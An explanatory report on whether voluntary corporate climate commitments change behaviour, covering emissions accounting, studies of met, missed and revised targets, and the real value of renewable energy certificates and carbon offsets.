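# Do voluntary corporate commitments on climate and digital standards change behaviour?

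## What a voluntary commitment is and what it means for one to work

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or an industry to do something that no law requires at the time. Companies have promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions, limit what they do with customers' data, remove certain material from their platforms and follow common technical standards. Since 2023, leading developers of artificial intelligence have made similar promises about safety.

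Governments began using voluntary commitments in environmental policy in the mid-1980s, hoping for cleaner factories without the cost and conflict of regulation. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, put the number of voluntary environmental programmes at perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. Many companies have also made their own climate promises. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, searched the published reports of 2,986 companies listed in the United States and found that about 1,000 had adopted an emissions target by 2024, and 676 had pledged to reach net-zero emissions.

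The timing in the definition matters because a law can later require what a company first promised voluntarily. If a company promised in 2020 to publish its emissions, and a law requires it to publish them from 2026, its reports from then on are no longer evidence that promises work.

### Who writes the terms

Researchers usually sort these commitments by who decides what the company must do. In the simplest case, the company or its trade association decides alone. A taxonomy in Resources (2007), the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, gives the example of McDonald's replacing its Styrofoam "clamshell" boxes with paper packaging.

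In a public voluntary programme, a government agency writes the terms and invites companies to join. The US Environmental Protection Agency did this in the early 1990s with its 33/50 programme. Members agreed to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals in return for public recognition. The programme aimed to cut releases from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995.

A government and an industry reach a negotiated agreement by bargaining over a target and a timetable. In 2001, for example, the British government concluded agreements on energy and carbon with 48 sector associations.

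The distinctions are not always clear in practice. Denmark offered its energy-intensive firms a rebate of nearly the whole carbon tax if they signed an agreement on energy efficiency, and a firm that broke the agreement had to pay the rebate back. No law required firms to sign, but refusing was expensive, and according to Resources, such tax relief makes the word "voluntary" somewhat hazy. In other cases, the terms come from neither the company nor a government. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a private body, checks companies' climate targets against its own rules, and more than 11,000 companies have set targets through it.

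### Targets, standards and conditions

A target is a result to reach by a date. To count as a measurable target in the database that Aldy and colleagues built, a statement had to concern the future, identify the type of target, and give an amount and a target year. "We aim to be a greener company" concerns the future but doesn't identify a type of target, an amount or a year, so nobody could show that the company had broken it.

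A standard is a way of doing things. ISO 14001, a widely used environmental standard, requires a facility to identify its environmental impacts, set goals for reducing them, check its progress and make corrections when it falls short. The facility chooses the goals, so it can follow the standard faithfully and still achieve little if its goals are modest. A promise to encrypt customers' messages is also a standard in this sense, because it specifies a practice but not how much safer customers will be.

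Other promises depend on a condition. The power company Constellation Energy has committed to carbon-free generation by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". That condition can excuse the company from its duty. Other conditions create a duty, in the form "if X happens, we will do Y". AI developers' frontier safety frameworks take this form. Each is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. If no test finds such a capability, a developer can keep its promise for years without applying any extra safeguards, so whether the promise works depends largely on whether the tests could find the capability.

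### The climate vocabulary

Companies count their emissions in three scopes, set out in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions*. Scope 1 covers sources that the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and lorries. Scope 2 covers the generation of the electricity, heat, steam and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain, from the production of the materials it buys to the use of the products it sells. For an oil company, Scope 3 includes the petrol its customers burn, so a target for Scopes 1 and 2 alone leaves out most of the emissions from its business. The latest edition of the accounting standard behind these categories dates from 2004, and a single combined standard is in preparation, according to GHG Protocol's *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026).

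A company measures its progress against an earlier year, called the base year. If it picks a year with unusually high emissions, it starts with part of its cut already made. Aldy and colleagues suggest that a large percentage cut from a high baseline could please people who care about the climate with the size of the percentage, and people who worry about costs with the high baseline. They leave open how often companies pick a high baseline.

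An absolute target limits a company's total emissions, while an intensity target limits its emissions per unit of output or revenue. A growing company can meet an intensity target and still emit more. If a cement maker cuts its emissions per tonne by 20 percent and raises its output by 30 percent, its total emissions rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The American utility Xcel Energy pledged to cut its emissions intensity by 7 percent from its 2003 level by 2012, and later to cut its total emissions by 23 percent from their 2005 level by 2017. Aldy and colleagues calculate that it missed both targets.

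For a company, "carbon neutral" and "net zero" mean different things, although climate scientists use them as equivalents for the planet as a whole. Both may involve offsets, which are purchased credits for emissions avoided or removed by somebody else. Under *Greenhouse gas management and climate change management and related activities* (2023), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a company is carbon neutral when it has made some reductions and balanced its remaining emissions with offsets. Those remaining emissions may be large. ISO's draft net zero standard (2026) is stricter, requiring a company to cut its emissions, including those of its value chain, to what it cannot feasibly eliminate. The company may then balance the rest only by removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and storing it. Paying somebody else to emit less does not count, a rule already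 in ISO's *Net Zero Guidelines* (2022).

A company that emits 80 units can call itself carbon neutral this year if it has made some cuts and buys 80 units of offsets. To reach net zero, it would first have to cut its emissions to about 10 units. Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, a law firm's summary of the SBTi's newest rules, puts the emissions expected to remain at 10 percent of the company's total or less. Aldy and colleagues note, however, that a company with a net zero target may in practice behave much like one that aims for carbon neutrality.

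### Four questions

People who disagree about whether voluntary commitments work are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether companies keep their promises, whether those promises caused a change in behaviour, whether the claimed results are real, or whether commitments lead to laws or hold them off.

Whether a company has kept a voluntary commitment depends on both what the company does and how the commitment is worded. In June 2026 the SBTi published a new version of its standard for companies. *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (Watson, 2026) explains that companies pursue their targets under the new version "on a best-efforts basis", meaning that they must use every available lever and deal with obstacles as they arise. A company could therefore miss its target and still claim to have kept its commitment. To check that claim, an outsider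 would have to judge the company's effort, which is much harder to measure than its emissions.

Showing that a commitment caused a change in conduct is harder still. The additional effect of a commitment is the part of the change that would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe what a company would have done had it promised nothing, so researchers have to estimate it. One common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in companies that made a pledge with the change in similar companies that did not. If emissions fell by 10 percent in the first group and by 7 percent in the second, the method attributes 3 percentage points to the pledge. That estimate is right only if emissions in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the pledge. There is reason to doubt this because, as Coglianese and Nash point out, whatever leads a company to join a programme,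 such as pressure from regulators or a committed management, also shapes what it does afterwards.

A programme's total effect is roughly the number of members multiplied by the average additional effect on each. Either number can be small. The US Environmental Protection Agency's flagship scheme, Performance Track, had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that might have joined. A large membership can also be misleading, because some members may be free riders that benefit from the programme's shared reputation without doing the work.

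A company can also claim a result that it didn't achieve. Coglianese and Nash cite research on the US Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry, where participants reported so selectively that they registered reductions while their emissions rose. A weak offset raises the same doubt, because the company counts a tonne of emissions as avoided when it may have been emitted anyway. A promise to delete users' data would also raise it if the company only hid the data from view.

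Voluntary commitments can also affect the law. Sometimes a legislature turns a voluntary standard or promise into a binding rule (codification). In other cases, a promise weakens or delays a law that would otherwise have passed (here called pre-emption by pledge). Companies have occasionally been open about wanting this. In the 1990s the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of American investor-owned utilities, argued that its members' voluntary efforts made government regulation unnecessary.

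### One company, several answers

A hypothetical company emits 100 units in its base year and promises to cut its emissions by 20 percent, to 80 units, by a later date. Its output stays level, and on that date it reports 80 units. Of the 20-unit reduction, 12 units came from power stations on the public grid burning less coal, and 5 came from the company selling a factory. Both changes would have happened without the promise.

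| Source of the fall | Units | Did less reach the atmosphere? | Could the promise have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner public grid | 12 | Yes | No |
| Sale of a factory | 5 | No, the new owner emits it | No |
| Everything else | 3 | Yes, if the company measured correctly | Possibly |

The company has kept its promise, according to its reported figures. The real fall is 15 units. At most 3 of those can be due to the promise, and higher fuel prices might have caused even those.

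Accounting rules deal with part of this. When a company sells a significant source of emissions, the GHG Protocol requires it to recalculate its base year as if it had never owned that source. Here the base year would drop to 95 units and a 20 percent cut would mean reaching 76, so at 80 the company would have missed its target, with a cut of just under 16 percent. But each company sets its own threshold for what is significant and need only disclose it. The SBTi requires a threshold of 5 percent or less, which this factory just meets. With a threshold of 10 percent, the same company would not have had to recalculate and would have met its target. The cleaner grid prompts no recalculation under any threshold, because it is a real change in emissions and the rules are meant to measure how much a company emits, not to establish why.

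The promise's effect on legislation could outweigh all of this. If parliament drops a bill that would have forced a further cut of 10 units, because ministers can point to the company's success, the promise has left emissions at least 7 units higher than they would have been without it. If parliament instead writes the promise into law and applies it to competitors that had promised nothing, the resulting cut could be many times the company's own 3 units.

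Suppose a second company, also starting at 100 units, promises to halve its emissions. It replaces its furnaces and cuts 35 units, mostly by its own work, but misses its target by 15. A ranking by promises kept would put it below the first company, and managers who expect such a ranking have a reason to promise less.

### Why a company would promise anything

A company may make a voluntary commitment to attract customers who will pay more for a greener product, good recruits who prefer an employer they can be proud of, or investors who care about the climate. It may also expect regulation and hope to stave it off, or welcome it because the company sells the cleaner substitute that the law would force others to use. Some managers also believe in the cause. Coglianese and Nash found support for several of these motives in earlier research. Companies that join environmental programmes tend to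 be larger, release more toxic chemicals, face more regulation and spend more on advertising than those that stay out.

Companies' own reports fit this picture. SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* describes a survey in which 95 percent of respondents said setting targets benefited their reputation, 80 percent their relations with investors and 72 percent their resilience to future regulation. It also found that 86 percent thought their targets had helped the pace of decarbonisation. This last figure is weak evidence of an effect because it reflects companies' opinions of their own targets, collected by the body that approves those targets.

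### Window dressing

Critics often accuse voluntary commitments of being window dressing, meaning that they improve how a company looks without changing what it does. This accusation can be tested. It is true of a particular commitment if the company's reputation improves and the additional effect is zero. It is false if companies that made the pledge then changed their conduct in a way that comparable companies did not, and no other difference between them explains the gap. The timing of the changes can help to show which is the case. One study of the 33/50 programme, summarised by Coglianese and Nash, found that members had made most of the reductions credited to the programme before it began, which suggests that they joined to get credit for work already done. A small study that finds no effect is weaker evidence of window dressing, because it may have missed a modest effect.

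The test leaves out intent because intentions are hard to observe and are a poor guide to effects. Aldy and colleagues, by contrast, describe greenwashing as announcing a target purely for the company's image, without meaning to do much about it. The managers of the first imaginary company may have believed in their promise completely, but if the last 3 units would have gone anyway, the promise had no additional effect. Conversely, a company that announced a target cynically may come to fear exposure and start cutting its emissions, so that the promise has an additional effect nobody there intended.

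## How often companies meet, revise or drop their climate targets

Researchers can check whether companies met their climate targets only after the deadlines have passed, and 2020 was the first year when enough targets came due for a large count. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 companies with targets for that year. Those companies' own operations emitted 2.5 billion tons of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5 percent of the world total.

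The data came from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which surveys companies about their emissions and targets on behalf of investors. Jiang and colleagues kept only targets that covered at least 80 percent of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions and ended more than three years after the base year. The average target in this sample was a cut of about 24 percent.

### The targets that expired in 2020

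Jiang and colleagues sorted the companies by what each had told CDP. A company achieved its target if it reported full completion in 2020 or earlier, and failed if it was still reporting on the target in 2021 but had not completed it. A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before 2021 without completing it, but still answered CDP's survey. By this count, 633 companies achieved their targets, 88 failed, and 320 had targets that disappeared.

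Of the 721 companies that reported a final result, 633 (88 percent) met their targets. That is 61 percent of all the companies that had set a target, and the true rate depends on what happened at the 320 companies that reported no final result. Many of these still disclosed their emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for those with absolute targets, and found that 63.2 percent would have missed. They could not do the same for intensity targets because they lacked the output or revenue figures. The table shows how much the overall success rate depends on what is assumed about the 320 companies.

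| Assumption about the 320 | Met | Missed | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 | 88 | 88% |
| All of them met their targets | 953 | 88 | 92% |
| 63.2 percent missed | 751 | 290 | 72% |
| All of them missed | 633 | 408 | 61% |

The 72 percent figure is probably the best single estimate, although it assumes that companies with intensity targets did about as well as those with absolute ones. It may also be a little too high, because a company that met one 2020 target and quietly dropped another counts as a success, and the sample excludes companies that stopped answering CDP's survey.

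*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) describes a typical case of a climate target disappearing. In 2017 Finnair, Finland's national airline, announced that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17 percent from 2013 levels. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention the target. The airline had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

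The pandemic explains few of the 2020 targets that disappeared, since only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020. Jiang and colleagues think some of these companies saw failure coming and others moved on to more ambitious goals. On average, companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as those that met their targets, but they were more likely to have fallen behind schedule in earlier years. Counting only acknowledged failures would place the energy sector among the most reliable industries, because it had just two, but it also had the highest rate of disappearance, at around 39 percent.

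### Little penalty for missing, some reward for announcing

Companies rarely drew attention to missed targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Of these, 26 acknowledged the miss in their reports, and only 16 used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Twelve companies in the whole sample issued a press release about the outcome of their target, all to announce a success.

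The press added little information about missed targets. Jiang and colleagues searched two large news databases and found coverage of 48 successes, 3 failures and no disappearances. Their search relied on words in headlines, so it would have missed articles that mentioned a failed target only in the body. Still, all three companies whose failures made the news (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear) had already admitted them in their own reports.

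The news may have hurt two of the three companies. In the days around the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares returned 5.8 percent less than the market's movements would have predicted, and FedEx's returned 4.2 percent less. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Share prices move for many reasons, so two cases prove little, but they raise the possibility that candid companies suffer more than those that keep quiet.

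Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volume for the failed companies as a group. A difference-in-differences comparison with successful companies also showed no significant worsening in media sentiment or environmental ratings and no significant rise in shareholder proposals. But failed companies with unambitious targets did receive lower environmental scores from the rating agency MSCI. CDP gave investors the 2020 results in October 2021, and the data end that year. With 88 failures and such a short follow-up, the study could have missed a modest or delayed penalty.

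Companies benefited from announcing targets. The media covered 89 companies when they announced their 2020 targets and 51 when the targets ended. Share prices did not respond significantly to the announcements, but the companies' long-term media sentiment and their environmental scores from two rating agencies improved. A company could therefore gain from a target it did not expect to meet. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies which set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records, and suggest that some had noticed how few consequences follow from missing a target. A more innocent explanation is that the greenest companies set targets first and the rest followed under pressure.

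The researchers wanted regulators to require companies to disclose their targets and yearly progress. This has become less likely in the United States. According to Aldy and colleagues, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024, suspended it immediately because of legal challenges, and signalled in May 2026 that it intended to repeal it.

Targets for 2025 have since fallen due, and the early signs are not encouraging. Walmart said in its 2025 report that it would probably miss its emissions target for that year. A report by the Conference Board, a business research group, found that 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and that many of those targets were at risk (Tonello 2026, *Emission Impossible*). Both are warnings about progress, so they cannot be compared with the final results for 2020. If CDP's data arrived on the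 same schedule as last time, investors would have received the 2025 results in autumn 2026.

### Why a high success rate can mislead

Even if 72 percent of companies did meet their targets, the figure would be weak evidence of how much they had to do. Suppose a company emitted 100 units in 2008 and 82 in 2015, then set a target of 20 percent below its 2008 level by 2020. It would need to cut only 2 more units in five years, yet it would count as meeting its target just as much as a company that made the whole 20 percent cut after setting one.

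Companies often set targets they have already met. *What drives companies' progress on their emission reduction targets?* (Bolay, Bjørn and colleagues, 2024) studied answers to CDP's 2020 survey and found that companies had already met about 19 percent of their targets in the year they set them. On average, a company had made 32 percent of the promised cut by the time it set the target. The targets already met at the start were also modest, with a median cut of 1 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for all targets in the study.

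Bolay and colleagues suggest that some of these companies may have chosen a base year with unusually high emissions. Some targets announced in 2015 or later used base years as far back as 1990. A company that cut its emissions early may reasonably want credit for it, so an old base year isn't always meant to mislead. But cuts made before a target was announced don't show that the company met its commitment.

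The study's percentages are based on 1,528 targets at 1,030 companies. It is often cited as covering 2,975 companies, but that is the number that disclosed a target in the survey. Many answers were incomplete, and Bolay and colleagues discarded 1,206 (44 percent) of the 2,734 targets with full data as inconsistent. In many cases, a company had given different base-year emissions in different parts of the same questionnaire. Jiang and colleagues also relied on companies' own reports to CDP, but they checked the outcomes against actual emissions cuts and read the sustainability reports of companies that missed their targets.

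To compare targets with different deadlines, Bolay and colleagues scored each one with a simple formula:

P = E − T + 1

Here E is the share of the promised cut that the company has made, and T is the share of the time that has passed since the base year. A company exactly on a straight line to its target scores 1. One that has made 60 percent of its cut in 30 percent of the time scores 0.6 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. The average score was 0.97, slightly behind schedule, but scores varied widely. Companies had met or were on track to meet 55 percent of the targets. For 15 percent they had cut emissions too slowly, and for 30 percent their emissions had risen since the base year.

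T starts at the base year, so a company can score well on the day it announces its target. The 55 percent therefore includes targets that were easy from the start.

Of the targets in this study that had reached their final year, companies had met 108, while in 96 cases emissions were no lower than in the base year. The success rate was therefore at most 53 percent, compared with 88 percent of reported outcomes in the study of 2020 targets. Differences in method probably explain some of the gap. Bolay and colleagues converted every target into an absolute target for Scope 1 and 2 emissions combined, so a growing company that met an intensity target could count as having failed. Jiang and colleagues judged each target as the company had worded it, and included targets that companies had met early. The 88 percent figure is therefore closer to the share of promises kept, while the 53 percent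 figure is closer to the share of cases in which total emissions fell as far as the promise implied.

All of these companies were also self-selected, because to appear in CDP's data on targets, a company had to adopt a target, receive the survey, answer it and agree to publication. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with 2020 targets had higher market values and better environmental performance than other companies that reported to CDP. The success rate of companies with targets is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if every company had to set one.

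### Whether harder targets fail more often

Studies disagree on whether hard targets fail more often, as one would expect if easy targets inflate the success rate. Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016), in *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion*, found that companies with more difficult targets completed a higher percentage of them. Bolay and colleagues found that companies with more ambitious targets made less progress, except when the Science Based Targets initiative had approved the target. Jiang and colleagues found no link between a target's ambition and its failure.

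These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a company can complete most of a target and still miss it. A company that promises a 10 percent cut in emissions and delivers 5 percent has completed half of its target, while one that promises 40 percent and delivers 28 percent has completed 70 percent. Both have missed their targets, but the second has cut its emissions by more than five times as large a percentage.

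The result of Ioannou and colleagues also has two possible explanations. Difficult targets may push managers to try harder, or companies already serious about cutting emissions may choose harder ones. Nobody assigned the targets at random, so the studies do not show which explanation is right. The exception for approved targets has the same problem. Outside checking may make ambitious promises more realistic, or companies with weak plans may not apply.

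Bolay and colleagues tested 120 possible influences on progress towards targets. The most useful predictor was how much of the targeted emissions cut a company had made before it set the target. Companies also did better with absolute targets than with intensity targets, and when they tied the board chair's pay to climate issues. Doing the same with the chief executive's pay made no significant difference. Together, the 19 factors that mattered explained only about 35 percent of the variation in progress.

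### What companies do before the deadline

Studies of expired targets include only targets that lasted until their final year, and many companies change theirs before then. To track those changes, Aldy and colleagues built the Salata Institute Corporate Climate Targets Database at Harvard University. It covers the companies that were in the Russell 3000 in June 2023. This index includes nearly all large and mid-sized listed American companies and many small ones.

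Teams of research assistants read the companies' annual reports, regulatory filings and sustainability reports from 2000 to 2024 and recorded every target they found. For some companies, two assistants worked separately and then resolved any differences between their entries. A quality controller reviewed each set of entries and searched again wherever the assistants had found no target. The researchers then looked for disagreements to investigate by comparing the results with other lists of targets and with a second version of the database, which they used language models to build from the same kinds of documents. Finally, they emailed each company its entry to check.

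Newspapers alone would have missed most of the companies with emissions targets. A language model searched three American business and general newspapers from 2005 to 2023 and found articles on the environment or climate that mentioned 374 of the companies. From those articles, it identified 27 companies with emissions targets. The companies' own documents showed that another 301 of the 374 had one.

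CDP's survey data, which most earlier studies used, missed less than the newspapers did but still left out many companies with targets. In 2023, just over 1,000 Russell 3000 companies had a target recorded in CDP's data or Harvard's. Of these, 39 percent were in both, 3 percent only in CDP's and 58 percent only in Harvard's. CDP covered a much larger share of the companies with targets in the early 2010s, so the omissions are less of a problem for the study of 2020 targets than for studies of recent ones. It is hard to say which way they bias the results. Companies that answer a detailed survey every year may well be more diligent than those that don't, in which case CDP's data would make the record look better than it is.

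In the Harvard database, 83 percent of the companies that had announced an emissions target revised one before its target year. About 15 percent of the revisions raised the target's ambition, 42 percent lowered it and 44 percent kept it the same (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). As Salvador (2026) points out in *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*, the 83 percent is a share of companies and the others are shares of revisions. The 42 percent is therefore not the share of companies that weakened their targets, since a company that lowered its target three times would count three times.

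The 44 percent figure also needs careful reading, because "ambition" here means the level of the target, not its date. The American utility AEP brought an 80 percent cut forward from 2050 to 2030, while PepsiCo pushed its net zero goal back from 2040 to 2050. Neither company changed the level of its target. Aldy and colleagues note that companies often moved the date when they kept the level.

Salvador reports that the number of companies in the database with climate targets fell 7 percent, from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 a year later. Some of the lost targets may simply have expired.

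### The position in late 2026

The number of companies worldwide with net zero targets has stopped growing but has not collapsed. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026*, published in November 2026 by a group of research organisations, found that 1,246 of the 1,957 listed companies it follows, or 64 percent, had net zero targets, up from 417 in 2020. Over the past year, the share with targets fell from 52 to 51 percent in the United States and rose from 23 to 28 percent in China.

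Only 11 percent of companies with net zero targets, or about 137, meet all seven of the group's minimum criteria for a credible target. They make up 7 percent of all the companies tracked. In 2023, Net Zero Tracker reported that 4 percent met a set of criteria from a United Nations campaign, which included covering all greenhouse gases and all three scopes, setting clear conditions for the use of offsets and publishing a plan. By 2026, 78 percent of companies with net zero targets had a plan for carrying them out, up from 69 percent a year earlier. All these criteria concern targets and plans, so a company could meet every one and still miss its target.

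The number of companies with targets can also stay stable while the targets themselves weaken. Net Zero Tracker examined the world's 50 largest listed companies and found that more were weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Most of the retreats have come since 2024, particularly at financial institutions and oil and gas companies. Some companies kept their net zero date but relaxed an interim milestone, covered fewer of their emissions or began to call a commitment an aspiration. Keeping a 2050 target requires little of a company now, so interim milestones are a better guide to what it intends to do this decade.

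Eco-Business' *Companies are not ditching net zero* argues, more hopefully, that companies are refining their goals and that critics pay too much attention to the ones they drop. Figures from the Science Based Targets initiative, reported by ESG Dive, offer some support. By the end of 2025, 12,353 companies had an approved target or had committed to setting one, and the share with only a commitment had fallen from 40 percent in 2023 to 21 percent. Both accounts can be true, since many smaller companies can be setting their first targets while some of the largest, which may matter more for emissions, retreat from theirs.

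### When a revision is honest

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a target. A company that buys a competitor has to recalculate its base-year emissions, and one that learns a technology will arrive late may do better to publish a realistic target than to keep one that nobody at the company believes in. FedEx, for example, said it was struggling to meet its target partly because sustainable aviation fuel was scarce, an explanation that outsiders could check and other companies could learn from.

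A useful way to tell whether a revision weakens a target is to compare the total emissions that the old and new targets allow. Suppose a company emitted 100 units in 2020 and promised to reach 50 by 2030. If it cuts at a steady rate and then stays at 50, it will emit 1,250 units between 2020 and 2040. If it replaces that target with a promise to reach 40 by 2040 and cuts steadily from 2020, it will emit 1,400 units over the same period, 12 percent more. A database that recorded only the percentage cut would still show the new target as more ambitious, because the cut rises from 50 to 60 percent.

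The timing and openness of a change also matter. Outsiders can judge a new target for themselves if the company adopts it while on schedule and keeps reporting progress against the old one, but not if the company drops a target after falling behind and stops mentioning it. PepsiCo weakened its promise by delaying it ten years, but it announced the delay. Finnair's new target for 2025 may have been more demanding than the one it replaced, but its 2020 accounts did not show whether it had kept its original promise.

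If companies set realistic targets and adjusted them honestly to new information, they should raise them about as often as they lower them. In the Harvard data, reductions in ambition outnumber increases by nearly three to one. This could mean that companies respond to bad news and ignore good news, which would be a way of escaping their commitments. But they may also have been too optimistic at the start, or have lost public support they had counted on. Many American companies adopted net zero targets soon after the Biden administration set a national goal of net zero by 2050, which the Trump administration has since abandoned. A company that weakened its target for that reason may be honest about why, but its promise always depended partly on government policy.

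## What a claim of carbon neutrality consists of

A company can meet a target on paper while its real emissions hardly change, because accounting rules let it use purchases to lower the total it reports. Claims of carbon neutrality rely on such purchases the most. The company measures its emissions, uses renewable energy certificates to lower the figure for its electricity, and buys enough offsets to report zero.

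A renewable energy certificate is a tradable record that a plant has generated one megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable electricity. The plant can sell the certificate separately from the electricity, in which case the certificate is called "unbundled". The buyer may then count one MWh of its own consumption as renewable, although its electricity still comes from the same grid.

Companies can count Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method is based on the electricity the company has contracted for, so any electricity it has matched with certificates counts as zero emissions.

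### A worked example

Suppose a company burns fuel that emits 10,000 tons a year and uses 100,000 MWh from a grid that emits 0.4 tons per MWh. It buys certificates for 90,000 MWh, and 14,000 offsets of one ton each.

| | Location-based (tons) | Market-based (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Electricity | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Total before offsets | 50,000 | 14,000 |
| After offsets, if all are real | 36,000 | 0 |
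| After offsets, if 16 percent are real | 47,760 | 11,760 |

The company can call itself carbon neutral because of the zero in the right-hand column. If its certificates led to no extra renewable generation and only 16 percent of its offsets are real, a fairer figure is 47,760 tons. If every certificate instead added a MWh of clean power that replaced average grid power, the fairer figure is 11,760 tons. The location-based method is also flawed, because it gives almost no credit to a company that pays for a new wind farm.

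The claim may also cover only a small part of the company's emissions. Microsoft's claim covered Scope 1, market-based Scope 2 and business flights. According to Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), these came to at most 0.66 million tons in the year to June 2024, or 4 percent of the 16.7 million tons the company reported in total.

### What certificates add

Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, studied 115 companies with science-based targets. The companies' combined reported Scope 2 emissions fell by 31 percent between 2015 and 2019, but by 10 percent without the certificates. If the trend continued, 42 percent of the Scope 2 cuts they had promised would not actually happen. These results assume that certificates cause no extra renewable generation, which earlier research supports.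 If certificates do cause some, the gap between reported and actual cuts is smaller.

Defenders of certificates reply that generators need the money. Beveridge & Diamond note that renewable power may rely on certificate sales and corporate power purchase agreements to fund new projects or keep up revenue. The argument is much stronger for the agreements, because a company commits to buying a plant's output for years, often before the plant is built, and a bank can lend against that commitment. A one-off purchase of certificates from a ten-year-old wind farm gives developers no reason to build another.

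Two companies can also claim the same clean power. If one buys a wind farm's certificates and its neighbour reports emissions using the grid average, the wind farm lowers both companies' figures. The neighbour could avoid this by using a "residual" figure that leaves out power others have claimed, but Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on the 2025 figures of Alphabet, Google's parent company, notes that comprehensive residual figures exist only for Europe, so double counting may result elsewhere.

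Timing is another weakness, because a company can cover a year's electricity use with solar certificates even if it uses much of that electricity at night. Google matched 100 percent of its 2025 consumption with renewable energy over the year, but ESG Dive reports that only about 65 percent of the energy it used was carbon-free. To close this gap, Google has begun buying granular certificates, which, as S&P Global (2026) explains, record the hour and place of generation.

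### What offsets are worth

An offset reduces emissions by a ton only if that ton would have been emitted without the buyer's money. For a forest project, this means estimating how many trees people would have cut down without the project. Project developers have usually made that estimate themselves, and they earn more credits if they predict more cutting.

West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, checked such forecasts for 26 projects in six countries. They compared deforestation in each project with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas where deforestation had followed a similar path before the project began. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects had enough published information for the researchers to count credits. Developers expected these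 18 to produce 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers estimated that 5.4 million of them (6 percent) represented real reductions.

Mitchard and colleagues (2023) replied in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* that the study used unsuitable data, matched its comparison areas poorly to the projects, and made calculation errors that biased it against finding an effect. They also objected that its findings on a couple of dozen projects had discredited more than a hundred, and feared that tropical forests would lose funding as a result.

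The doubts about offsets don't rest on that study alone, however. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar measures carried out without credits. The projects accounted for almost a billion tons of credits, a fifth of all those issued. Less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions, though the share varied a great deal by type:

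| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Cleaner cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No significant reduction |

If credits achieve an average of 16 percent of the reductions they claim, a company would need about six to offset one ton. A careful buyer could do better than that average, while a company that buys the cheapest credits could easily do worse. Newer credits may be better, since Verra, the largest certifier, replaced its rules for forest projects in late 2023.

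Others defend offsets as a source of money for climate projects, whether or not they cancel the buyer's emissions. Francesco Starace, who chairs the Science Based Targets initiative, writes in the foreword to its new standard (SBTi, 2026) that carbon finance is necessary to meet international climate goals and that companies willing to support it deserve recognition. That is a good reason to pay for a forest project, but it doesn't justify calling the company's own emissions zero. Courts and lawmakers have begun to restrict that claim.

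### How far the total can move

IIASA's *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026) cites research showing that accounting choices alone can change a company's reported emissions by roughly a factor of two, enough to make the same company look like a leader or a laggard. It announces a Perspective, an article that argues a position, by Ramana Gudipudi and colleagues in *Nature Sustainability*, and doesn't present the figure as a new measurement. Gudipudi and colleagues propose common accounting rules for each industry, so that two food companies, for instance, would use the same rules to count emissions from farming and refrigeration.

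Google's emissions for 2025 vary by about that much:

| Method | Million tons |
|---|---|
| Google's "ambition-based" footprint | About 14.5 |
| Full inventory, market-based electricity | 18.8 |
| Full inventory, location-based electricity | 31.2 |

The last two figures are sums from the inventory that Ernst & Young reviewed. The first follows from *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), in which Google's chief sustainability officer puts avoided emissions at over 58 million tons and says the footprint would otherwise have been five times larger. Google measures progress towards its climate goals with the smallest figure, which leaves out some purchases that Google considers peripheral or hard to influence and subtracts certificates for part of its suppliers' electricity and for sustainable aviation fuel.

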